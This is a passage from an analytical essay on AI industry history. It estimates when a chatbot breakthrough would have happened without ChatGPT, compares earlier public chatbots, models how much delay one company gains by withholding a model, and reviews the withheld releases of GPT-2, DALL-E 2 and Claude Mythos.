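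Pichai has since been more specific. In April 2023 he told the Wall Street Journal, "We were iterating to ship something" (quoted in Crouse, 2023, *Google CEO says ChatGPT AI rival is coming*). At the Dreamforce conference in October 2025, he said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (also reported in City AM, *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*). On Cheeky Pint, he imagined Google shipping its version of ChatGPT "nine months later or something like that".

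"A few months" after ChatGPT could mean any time from February to May 2023, so on that estimate Google could have launched before the cut-off. Nine months would mean the end of August. Pichai did not say on the podcast what he was counting from, but he was discussing ChatGPT, so its launch is the natural starting point. Neither figure comes from a dated plan, and a chief executive who wants to show that his company did not miss the chatbot has good reason to make the gap sound short, so August is more believable than February.

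Press accounts of the 2025 remarks disagree about what Pichai was admitting. The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously* attributes the delay to a culture of caution rather than a lack of capability. But NDTV quotes Pichai as saying that the chatbot still had many issues and that Google had not got it to a level where people would have accepted it from Google. By this account, LaMDA worked but fell short of Google's standard, which was higher than OpenAI's.

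The evidence that Bard was a reaction to ChatGPT is much stronger. Grant and Metz describe a memo and an audio recording showing that Pichai had upended the work of many groups to respond to it, and that teams had new assignments until a conference in May. Google even asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). It announced Bard on 6 February 2023, days after Pichai had promised investors a release "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

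*Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that at another all-hands meeting on 2 March, an employee called the launch of AI products a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, because Google had worked on AI for a long time. Both had a point, since Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which was years-old technology, but Google had only decided that winter to turn it into a public chatbot. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, told the same meeting that Bard "has not launched" and was still an experiment.

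Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch and ten days before the cut-off, but only to people in the United States and Britain who had joined a waiting list. The company had declared an emergency, recalled its founders and moved staff from other work, and it still did not have a chatbot open to everyone by 31 March. It would hardly have moved faster without pressure from ChatGPT, unless it had already scheduled a wide release before November. Its executives have since said nothing to suggest that it had.

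Most of Google's reasons for waiting concerned what it could lose by launching. A rival could change its mind most quickly by showing that it could lose more by waiting, and ChatGPT did this within three weeks. If OpenAI had released no chatbot, the product most likely to have had the same effect was the new Bing, which Microsoft had planned to present in late February. If Google had responded to Bing as quickly as it did to ChatGPT, it would have released a chatbot around mid-June.

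Without any such shock, Google would have needed better test results, probably from a version trained with RLHF, and a manager willing to accept the remaining risk. Its developer conference in May 2023 would have been a natural occasion to announce a larger trial. That would fit Google's earlier pace, since it took 15 months after announcing LaMDA to let a small group of outsiders try it.

### Whether a cautious Google chatbot would have had the same effect

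Google would easily have gotten attention for LaMDA. Millions of people had heard of it because of Lemoine, and many would have wanted to see for themselves whether it seemed alive. A link on Google's home page could have brought it tens of millions of users within days, much faster than ChatGPT grew.

But a company willing to put that link on its home page would already have overcome its caution. A more cautious Google would have used a waiting list, limited the subject and length of conversations, and trained the chatbot to refuse anything risky. Much of ChatGPT's appeal came from people setting it unexpected tasks and posting the results, and such limits leave little room for that. The Test Kitchen had been open to some outsiders for three months before ChatGPT appeared, and very few people outside the industry noticed.

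Google might also have reached a mass audience without a sudden breakthrough. It could have added a few answers written by a language model to its search results, then more, then the option to ask a follow-up question. Hundreds of millions of people would have used the model, and many would have seen it as a slightly better search engine. The overhang would have shrunk gradually, with no single week in which investors and governments changed their minds.

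A rough estimate of the no-OpenAI case, ignoring any response to Bing, might start with a 10 per cent chance that Google would have released a general chatbot by the end of February 2023. If there was then a 20 per cent chance that the chatbot would have been open to everyone, and a 50 per cent chance that an open chatbot would have caused a public breakthrough by 31 March, the overall chance is 1 per cent. Extending the deadline to the end of 2023 and raising the three chances to 60, 50 and 60 per cent gives 18 per cent. These probabilities are guesses, but the chance of a breakthrough by 31 March stays below 10 per cent unless Google was far closer to a launch than its executives have claimed.

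## Why earlier public chatbots did not break through

Google kept its chatbot from the public in 2022, but other developers let people use their models. By the end of November, people had been able to use OpenAI's language models on a web page called the Playground, chat with bots from Meta and the start-up Character.AI and, for three days, try Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing. None had an effect close to ChatGPT's. If public access to a capable model had been enough, the breakthrough should have come months earlier.

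### OpenAI's Playground

OpenAI built the Playground for software developers who wanted to try its models before writing programs that used them. Tens of thousands of developers were already using its service, according to OpenAI (2021), when the company removed its waiting list in November 2021. Almost anyone in a supported country could then sign up. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) lists Cuba, Iran and Russia among the countries excluded.

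The available models soon improved. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced in January that InstructGPT was now the default, after more than a year of testing with customers. In March, OpenAI released text-davinci-002, which it later counted as one of its GPT-3.5 models. The public could therefore use a model closely related to ChatGPT's eight months before ChatGPT was released.

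In *How to use the GPT-3 language model*, Willison (2022) describes a Twitter poll in which he asked whether people had tried GPT-3, and why or why not. The most common answer by far was "No, I don't know how to". He blamed the marketing. OpenAI sold GPT-3 as an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and that sounds like a lot of work. In fact, new users needed only an email address and a phone number to sign up, and could then type into a box and press a button. New accounts came with $18 of credit that lasted three months, and each query cost less than 10 cents. The credit paid for at least 200 queries, so the price hardly explains why so few people tried it.

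The Playground was still odd to use. The model wrote its answer into the same box as the request, and users had to type any follow-up question below it and resubmit the whole text. Results depended so much on wording that Willison compared the process to casting spells. InstructGPT also followed many harmful instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that training a model to do what users ask could make it easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem.

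Many more people had read text by OpenAI's models without visiting the Playground. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that, by March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 and the company's service was producing 4.5 billion words a day. At the 1,500 tokens (about 1,100 words) per visit assumed earlier, ChatGPT's five million daily visits would produce 5.5 billion words. On that estimate, OpenAI's models produced nearly as much text in early 2021 as ChatGPT did two years later, although some of it came from smaller versions of GPT-3. People read this text in products with other names, and it did little to reduce the overhang.

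### BlenderBot 3

Meta's BlenderBot 3, which opened on 5 August 2022, looked much more like ChatGPT. Visitors to its free website could talk to it about almost anything in a chat window. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes two versions that ran on the site. The larger used OPT-175B, Meta's 175-billion-parameter equivalent of GPT-3. The smaller had only 3 billion parameters, so some visitors were judging a far weaker model.

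Before each reply, BlenderBot decided whether to search the internet. When it searched, it wrote a query, picked out a relevant passage from the results and based its reply on that passage. It also stored details users had told it, such as the colour of their cat. A separate classifier checked the user's message and the draft reply for unsafe content, and BlenderBot changed the subject if the classifier flagged either one.

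Only adults in the United States could use Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. They had to accept that it was for research and entertainment, and promise not to provoke it into saying offensive things, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Within days it was repeating antisemitic stereotypes and gave seemingly uncertain answers about whether Joe Biden was president, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*. In a CNN story that ABC 17 News also ran as *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus advised people not to take such systems seriously. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the replies painful but defended public demos as the way to build better systems, according to Fortune (2022).

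Meta left the site up despite bad publicity. Offensive replies were rare. Users who gave feedback had marked fewer than 300 of 260,000 messages (0.11 per cent) as inappropriate.

Meta collected 70,000 BlenderBot conversations in about the first four days. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share by 17 November. If the two figures are comparable, BlenderBot had some 17,500 conversations a day at first and about 1,600 a day later. The later figure is probably too low, because some users chose not to share their conversations. Meta had also advertised a little at the start, but interest clearly faded. Over the whole period BlenderBot averaged around 2,200 shared conversations a day, while ChatGPT had about five million daily visits two months after its launch. BlenderBot's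 restriction to American adults cannot explain a gap of that size.

BlenderBot was reasonably good at small talk. Crowd workers rated 83 per cent of its messages as good. They found only 1 per cent inappropriate, compared with 10 per cent of the messages people wrote to it. It was worse at making sense. Shuster and colleagues compared it with text-davinci-002 on questions about recent news, which favoured BlenderBot because text-davinci-002 could not search. Judges found BlenderBot's answer more up to date in 82 per cent of comparisons, but found text-davinci-002's more sensible in 57 per cent.

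Its training data also consisted mostly of conversations and factual questions, with little to prepare it for writing essays or computer code. Users' messages averaged ten words. Xu and colleagues classified about a quarter of the conversations as hostile or as attempts to trick the chatbot. Meta's safety measures made it duller too. The company acknowledged that avoiding sensitive topics could make replies seem irrelevant, and people have little reason to return to a chatbot that changes the subject when they ask a serious question.

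### Character.AI and Galactica

In September 2022, Character.AI opened its chatbot for free to anyone with a web browser. The chatbot ran on the company's own model, of undisclosed size. Users talked to characters such as celebrities, historical figures and fictional heroes, or described new ones for the model to play. It attracted enthusiasts, including people who followed AI closely, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many people used it before ChatGPT's release.

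John Schulman's account of earlier chatbots helps to explain why Character.AI had less effect than ChatGPT. In Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman recalled that Google's Meena and LaMDA were very good at chat, but that the examples in the papers were mostly for fun, with the model pretending to be someone. He said they were "not so functional" that they could help him reorganise his code. He was not speaking of Character.AI, but its founders had worked on both Google systems and built their product around similar role-play. A role-play chatbot can be very popular, but it gives investors and governments less reason to revise their view of AI than one that can fix a program. Character.AI grew quickly in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the public curious about chatbots, so its growth is poor evidence of what it would have achieved without ChatGPT.

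Galactica had nearly the opposite strengths. It was a 120-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on scientific literature, including 48 million papers, and it was not a chatbot. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the model scored 20.4 per cent on MATH, a test of competition problems, against 8.8 per cent for PaLM, a Google model more than four times as large. On a test of writing equations, it scored 68.2 per cent, against 49 per cent for the latest GPT-3 at the time.

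Meta put a free demo of Galactica online in mid-November and advertised it as able to summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. Users soon showed that it invented plausible nonsense, some of it offensive. Meta took the demo down after three days, which is too short a time to learn anything about demand. The Conversation notes that the code remained available, but only people with suitable computers and some skill could have used it.

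ChatGPT also invented facts, but the public forgave it. Pineau's explanation to VentureBeat (2023) was that people had suddenly expected Galactica to be a product that would write their papers, when Meta had meant it as research. OpenAI was careful to promise less. Liam Fedus told MIT Technology Review, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the company "didn’t want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Expectations can only be part of the answer, since Pineau also described Galactica's release as low-key. The audiences differed too. Scientists check facts for a living, and a false citation makes a scientific article useless, but people could also use ChatGPT for things that don't need checking, such as a limerick about a colleague.

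Galactica's reception also made Meta less likely to produce a breakthrough. When the company released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said this was because people "threw vitriol at our face" over Galactica.

### Five features compared

| Product | Model strength | Training for dialogue | Refusal of harmful requests | Price | Breadth of use |
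|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground with text-davinci-002 | High | Little; mainly single instructions | Weak | $18 of credit, then a few cents a query | Almost any writing task, and some programming |
| BlenderBot 3 | Moderate | Yes | Changed the subject | Free | Small talk and factual questions |
| Character.AI | Undisclosed, but fluent | Yes | Some filtering | Free | Mostly role-play |
| Galactica | High in science | No | Unreliable | Free | Scientific writing |
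| ChatGPT | High | Yes | Usually refused, with lapses | Free | Almost any writing task, and programming |

ChatGPT was the only one of the five to do well on every feature. But five products are too few to show how much each feature contributed. Model strength and breadth are especially hard to separate, because a weak model cannot do many different tasks well. Each company also launched its product only once, and luck may have played a large part.

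The table shows that some combinations of features were not enough for a breakthrough. BlenderBot was a free chatbot trained for dialogue, and the Playground gave the public access to a strong, versatile model, but neither broke through. The table cannot show that any single feature was necessary, because no product lacked only one.

The Playground comes closest to a controlled comparison, particularly with text-davinci-003, released at about the same time as ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that a chat interface on that model would have been "decently close" to ChatGPT. The model was good at prose and poetry but worse at sticking to facts and recognising its limits. Most of the difference between the Playground and ChatGPT was therefore in dialogue training, refusals, price and presentation.

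Schulman thought dialogue training mattered partly because it gave the people who wrote and judged the training data a clearer task. They had to guess what "helpful" meant when rating a continuation of some text, but almost everyone has an idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Their judgements of dialogue gave the model a more coherent personality. Early versions of ChatGPT still claimed to have sent an email or called a taxi. The team wrote examples in which the model explained that it could not do such things, and about 30 were enough to correct the behaviour, even for abilities the examples did not mention.

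His account also suggests that the underlying model mattered. OpenAI's chatbot could browse the web during development, but the team emphasized this less because the model already had so much knowledge. BlenderBot relied on search to fill gaps in its model's knowledge.

ChatGPT's refusals probably mattered more to OpenAI than to its users, who did not come to a chatbot to have requests refused. In its launch post, reproduced by Ready Tensor, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions and said it was using an automatic filter to block some unsafe content. The refusals and the filter were imperfect, but they worked well enough to spare OpenAI the kind of backlash Meta faced over Galactica, which helped keep ChatGPT online while its audience grew.

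### What was missing before ChatGPT

BlenderBot had trouble making sense, which supports Christiano's view that earlier chatbots failed mainly because their models were too weak. If a stronger model was all that was missing, one would have arrived eventually, because several companies were training better models and could continue without foreseeing a mass market for chatbots.

The Playground is harder to reconcile with his view, because neither OpenAI nor its customers turned text-davinci-002 into a popular chatbot. This suggests that the public lacked a free, general and tolerably safe product, which supports Habryka, because somebody had to choose to offer one. Better models would have made offering one cheaper and less embarrassing, but somebody would still have had to decide to do it.

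Christiano reasonably replies that text-davinci-002 was noticeably worse than ChatGPT in conversation, and that the public might not have been impressed by anything much below ChatGPT's level. In that case, text-davinci-003 was the first model on sale that was good enough, and the eight quiet months are weak evidence about what would have followed. Nobody had the chance to build on text-davinci-003 without knowing about ChatGPT. The record of 2022 can't settle this point, but it does show that without ChatGPT, the outcome in early 2023 would have depended heavily on whether another company chose to release a free chatbot built on a model it paid to use.

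### Which small companies could have done it

The simplest route was to rent a model from OpenAI. Schulman thought an outside company able to train GPT-3.5 further could have made something close to ChatGPT. The company would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers, rather than a single collection of human-written dialogues. This would have taken considerable work, but a competent start-up could have done it.

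Running the service would have been harder to afford. At the prices Willison gave, a visit with five queries would have cost the start-up between 5 and 45 cents, so five million visits a day would have cost between $7.5 million and $67.5 million a month. If traffic had grown evenly to that level over 65 days, about as long as ChatGPT took to pass 30 million users, the start-up would have paid OpenAI between $8 million and $73 million in that time. Some start-ups could have paid the lower amount, but hardly any could have paid the higher one without new investors.

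A company could still have launched despite these costs by starting small and limiting how much each person used. But the costs would have made it difficult to keep the chatbot free and open to everyone during the weeks of fastest growth, which is when ChatGPT became a public breakthrough. With 30 million users, the monthly bill comes to between $0.25 and $2.25 per user, so a $20 monthly subscription would cover it if between one in 80 and one in nine users paid. In 2022, though, nobody had shown that ordinary people would pay for a chatbot.

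A start-up that rented its model from OpenAI also depended on OpenAI's permission. In early 2022 OpenAI still reviewed customers' applications before launch, and it banned uses such as political campaigning and adult content. It would probably have noticed a free general chatbot growing quickly on its servers. It could then have refused to supply the model, or rushed out a competing product, as it did after hearing rumours about Anthropic's chatbot.

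Companies with their own models did not need OpenAI's approval. Anthropic had decided against a public launch. Character.AI was the best placed of the others, since it had a capable model, a free website and little fear of embarrassment. But before ChatGPT, it had little reason to think that people wanted an assistant more than a cast of characters. Llama did not give start-ups a quick way to launch a chatbot either. The model leaked a week after its release, but Meta did not allow commercial use until Llama 2 in July, and a start-up that began work in March had almost no time left before the cut-off.

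Small companies moved quickly after ChatGPT's release. In December 2022 the search start-ups Perplexity and You.com opened free services that answered questions with a language model. You.com's chatbot came more than three weeks after ChatGPT, so it shows only that a small company could build one. Perplexity launched about a week after ChatGPT and must already have been preparing its service, but that service was a search engine that wrote short answers with links, a much narrower product than ChatGPT.

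Without OpenAI, a small company would have had to launch a chatbot that was useful for almost everything and keep it free while millions of people arrived. The chance that any small company would have done this by 31 March was perhaps one in twenty. That chance would have risen a good deal by the end of the year, as strong models became cheaper and easier to obtain.

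## How much delay one company can buy by holding back

A company can delay the public breakthrough by keeping its chatbot private, but the length of the delay depends less on how long it is willing to wait than on how many rivals are close to launching and how soon they would launch.

### A model of independent launches

Suppose each company launches a good, free chatbot at a constant monthly rate, independently of the others. A company with a rate of 1/4 takes four months on average, and one with a rate of 1/12 takes a year. The rates add up, so the expected wait for the first launch by any company is 1/(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + ...) months, and the chance of at least one launch within T months is 1 − exp(−T(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + ...)).

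For example, Anthropic and OpenAI might each have a rate of 1/4, Google 1/12, and all other companies combined 1/12. Time zero is when Anthropic has a chatbot it could release.

| Companies free to launch | Combined monthly rate | Expected wait (months) | Chance of a launch within four months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2/3 | 1.5 | 93 |
| All except Anthropic | 5/12 | 2.4 | 81 |
| All except Anthropic and OpenAI | 1/6 | 6 | 49 |

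Anthropic's restraint delays a public breakthrough by only 0.9 months if OpenAI is free to launch. If OpenAI also holds back, Anthropic's restraint adds 3.6 months, extending the wait from 2.4 months to six. OpenAI alone can also add only 0.9 months, while the two companies together can add 4.5.

More generally, if a company's own rate is r and its rivals' combined rate is R, holding back adds r/(R(R + r)) months. R appears twice in the denominator, so the delay shrinks quickly as the field grows. Suppose each company working alone would take six months on average. By holding back, one of two such companies can add three months, one of three can add a month, one of five can add nine days, and one of ten can add two days.

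The rates are invented, and 1/12 is probably too high for both Google and the small companies, because they were far from having a free, general chatbot in late 2022. The model also counts launches, many of which would not have caused a public breakthrough. Halving those two rates doubles the wait without Anthropic and OpenAI to 12 months and lowers the chance of a launch within four months to 28 per cent. But it raises the delay Anthropic can gain alone only from 0.9 to 1.3 months. The estimate for joint restraint therefore depends heavily on how close other companies were to launching, although the estimate for one company is fairly robust.

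### When companies react to one another

Real companies watch each other, so their launches are not independent. Suppose the rumour about Claude raised OpenAI's rate from 1/4 to 0.6. With Anthropic holding back, the expected wait would be 1.3 months, shorter than the 1.5 months expected if Anthropic had stayed in the running and OpenAI had heard nothing. Holding back shortens the expected wait whenever the news that comes with it raises the rivals' combined rate by more than the company's own rate, which happens here once OpenAI's rate passes 1/2.

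This comparison combines the effect of the rumour with the effect of keeping Claude private. If the rumour would have spread anyway, the expected wait would have been just under one month with Anthropic still competing to release first, so holding back still added about ten days. Even by this measure, which is more favourable to Anthropic, the rumour removed almost two thirds of the delay that holding back could otherwise have added.

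A competitor's reaction can also lengthen a delay. If OpenAI had known that Anthropic was waiting and had slowed down in response, halving its own rate to 1/8, the expected wait would have been 3.4 months, and Anthropic's restraint would have delayed the breakthrough by 1.9 months. But OpenAI's executives apparently believed that Anthropic was about to launch.

Companies also tend to be ready at about the same time, because they read the same papers and buy the same chips. When one company has something impressive to withhold, its rivals are probably further along than they look. If all the rivals' rates were twice as high as assumed, Anthropic alone could have delayed the breakthrough by only eight days.

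### Where the prisoner's dilemma fits

The same rates can be used to check Amodei's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company values launching first at 100 points, and each month before anyone launches at 12 points because it wants more time for safety work. If no company holds back, Anthropic has a 37.5 per cent chance of launching first (its share of the combined rate). If OpenAI holds back, that rises to 60 per cent. Anthropic's expected scores are as follows.

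| | OpenAI stays in the running | OpenAI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stays in the running | 56 | 89 |
| Anthropic holds back | 29 | 72 |

Whatever OpenAI does, Anthropic scores more by racing than by holding back. OpenAI has the same rate and faces the same choice, so the two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma where both race and score 56 points each, although each would have scored 72 if both had held back.

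But the comparison holds only in a narrow range, when a month of delay is worth between about 8 and 17 points. Below that, both companies prefer the race and there is no dilemma. Between 17 and 42 points, each company prefers to do whatever the other does, which game theorists call an assurance game. Above 42 points, a company holds back regardless of its rival.

Amodei kept Claude private without any promise from OpenAI to hold back too. In this model, that makes sense if he valued delay very highly, if he expected OpenAI to wait anyway, or if being first was worth little to a start-up that could hardly have served the users. If he had learned that OpenAI was about to launch and that Anthropic could win the market, only the first reason would still have justified waiting.

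The remedy depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to penalize companies that don't wait, for example by law. In an assurance game, each company needs only reliable evidence that the others are waiting. If one company puts no value on delay, it gains nothing from an agreement, and the others can restrain it only through outside pressure.

Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted "to change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma". Anthropic's policy was not to release models above certain capability levels without strong enough safeguards. The company intended the policy to pressure competitors to make similar commitments, and eventually to inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that companies could easily abandon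 such voluntary commitments for profit. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped from its policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Competitors who face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without a law, since each can punish the other in the next round. With the scores in the table, a company that stops cooperating gains about 17 points once and then loses about 16 in every later round. The threat of punishment is therefore enough to sustain cooperation if companies give each round at least about half as much weight as the one before. But a fluent chatbot could surprise the public for the first time only once, so a company that stopped cooperating in 2022 didn't have to fear punishment in a second round of the same game.

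### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had openly experimented with holding back more than three years before ChatGPT. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Amodei co-wrote while working there, explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce and publish GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the implications.

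OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, almost nine months after announcing it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, describes the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

Other groups caught up well before November. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet released a full-size model. Some had deliberately followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted staged releases, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a model about as large as those already public. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he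 had replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish it in defiance of this policy, though OpenAI's statement implies that he had not done so by August.

Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that the students had no previous experience with language models. OpenAI had not released its training data, so the students collected their own the same way, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They adapted the code of Grover, the model from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, whose makers had also withheld its larger versions. The copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

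OpenAI's restraint therefore kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months, a long time for something that several groups could copy. If five groups had each been ready to publish at a rate of 1/4 per month, the first release would have come after 24 days on average. Other groups needed part of the six months to build their copies, but the rest of the delay probably came from their willingness to follow OpenAI's lead without a formal agreement. Waiting was easier because a text generator was worth little money in 2019, so a group that held back lost mainly some attention.

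OpenAI also used the time for research. Its partners at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI's own work suggested that automatic detectors were accurate only in the low to mid 90s, and it thought a useful detector would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. But its decisions increasingly depended on its rivals. It released the medium-sized model in May partly because many others could already train something similar. By the time it released the full model in November, other groups had released larger ones, and OpenAI had kept to its schedule mainly to complete the experiment.

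### DALL-E 2 in 2022

Competitors were less willing to follow OpenAI when it restricted access to DALL-E 2, its image generator. OpenAI announced the system on 6 April 2022 (Kahn, 2022, *Move over, Photoshop*). It first let in 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and then about 1,000 people a week, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). On 20 July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list. Michigan Public (2022) reported that day that it was still unclear whether the general public would ever get full access.

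About a week later, the start-up Midjourney opened its own image generator to everyone. The Decoder's *Midjourney* called it the strongest competitor so far, though still far behind DALL-E 2. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August (Willison 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). The Conversation considered it a rival to DALL-E 2 in capability. Anyone could download the whole model. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, it needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it ran on many home computers.

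The public therefore had an equivalent of DALL-E 2 after 138 days. OpenAI dropped its waiting list 37 days later, on 28 September. Romero (2022) remarked in *What You May Have Missed #3*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that most of his readers already had access or were using a competitor, and that DALL-E was less attractive than it had been in April.

Google and Meta also had similar systems but said the systems were not ready for the public, according to a Washington Post article excerpted by beSpacific. Three of the best-equipped companies were therefore holding back at the same time, and a start-up still ended the delay. This suggests that plans that depend on the caution of large companies are unreliable.

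OpenAI's preview may have encouraged its competitors, much as the rumour about Claude later hurried OpenAI. The Washington Post credited the preview with triggering an explosion of image generators. It cannot have been the only cause, since Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* traces the model to its developers' earlier research. But when thousands of people share a demonstration online, competitors can see that the technology works and that the public wants it.

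The months of restricted access did improve DALL-E 2. By July, OpenAI was blocking uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and had made its filters more accurate, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter too, but users could adjust it. OpenAI could decide how safe its own product would be, but it had no control over the first unrestricted one. The episode also helps explain Altman's October 2022 worry about Stability, which had just undercut one of OpenAI's careful releases.

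Stability had also planned a gradual release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, leaked 12 days after the company first offered access to a version on its own servers. A waiting list can control access to a model only while its weights stay on the company's servers.

### Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic held back a model again in 2026, this time publicly. In October, Amodei defended the company's record in a post on X, listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, a small group of partners could use them for cyber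 defence.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The British government's AI Security Institute described one of its tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for triggering alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. It thought more models with these abilities were likely.

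OpenAI soon had a comparable model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent on expert tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and finished a simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. In May, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos in six. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, so Anthropic may still have been somewhat ahead.

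The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* on 13 May, 36 days after Anthropic's announcement, that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. Counting from February, Anthropic's restraint kept such abilities from the general public for about three months. The last weeks before June gave Anthropic time to finish its safeguards, but people who wanted a comparable model could already use OpenAI's.

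OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in the few weeks after the announcement, so it must have been working on the model already. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that these abilities are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. If so, OpenAI would have produced a similar model even if Anthropic had kept its methods completely secret.

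Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The claim is believable, though he was defending the company against a critic. The case also shows why a company's loss from holding back is a poor measure of the resulting delay. Anthropic gave up about four months of general sales, but OpenAI was selling a comparable model for at least part of that time.

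The announcement caused public alarm although almost nobody could use the model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, published in June, Gary Marcus recalled worried coverage in the New York Times, meetings in Washington and a jump in Anthropic's valuation. He took the model's release, two months after the announcement, as proof that the danger had been exaggerated, and compared it to GPT-2, which some of the same people had withheld. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic had added safeguards by June and a rival's model had removed part of the reason for waiting. But Marcus has a point about incentives, since a company that announces a model and calls it too dangerous to release gets some of the publicity of a launch while it waits.

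Mythos caused alarm, whereas investors and governments hardly reacted when people read about LaMDA in the summer of 2022. By 2026, officials had used chatbots for years and a government institute had tested Mythos, so they had better reasons to believe what they heard about it. A company can therefore withhold a product and still change what governments think AI can do.

### How long the lead lasts

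| Model withheld | Starting date | Comparable model open to the public | Interval | General access to the withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | 14 February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | About 6 months | November 2019 |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 4.5 months | 28 September 2022 |
| Claude Mythos | February 2026 | GPT-5.5, by 13 May 2026 | About 3 months | June 2026 |

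The three intervals average four and a half months, but three cases are very few. If the intervals followed the simple model with one common rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average would be about 2 to 22 months. The starting dates are also not quite comparable, because OpenAI must have had GPT-2 and DALL-E 2 for some time before it announced them. And people remember famous cases, which are often famous because competitors were hurrying to copy them.

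In each case the company kept restricting its model for weeks or months after the public had an alternative. The extra time may have been useful for testing, but it did not delay public access to the capability.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also limit a delay. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can still change the safeguards or cut off a customer, but nobody can recall an open model. In two cases, the first good equivalent was itself an open model. The copy of GPT-2 appeared after about six months, and Stable Diffusion after four and a half. The open equivalent of Mythos took longer. Constantin reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described GLM-5.3, an open model from China, as nearly matching Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and four months after it went on general sale.

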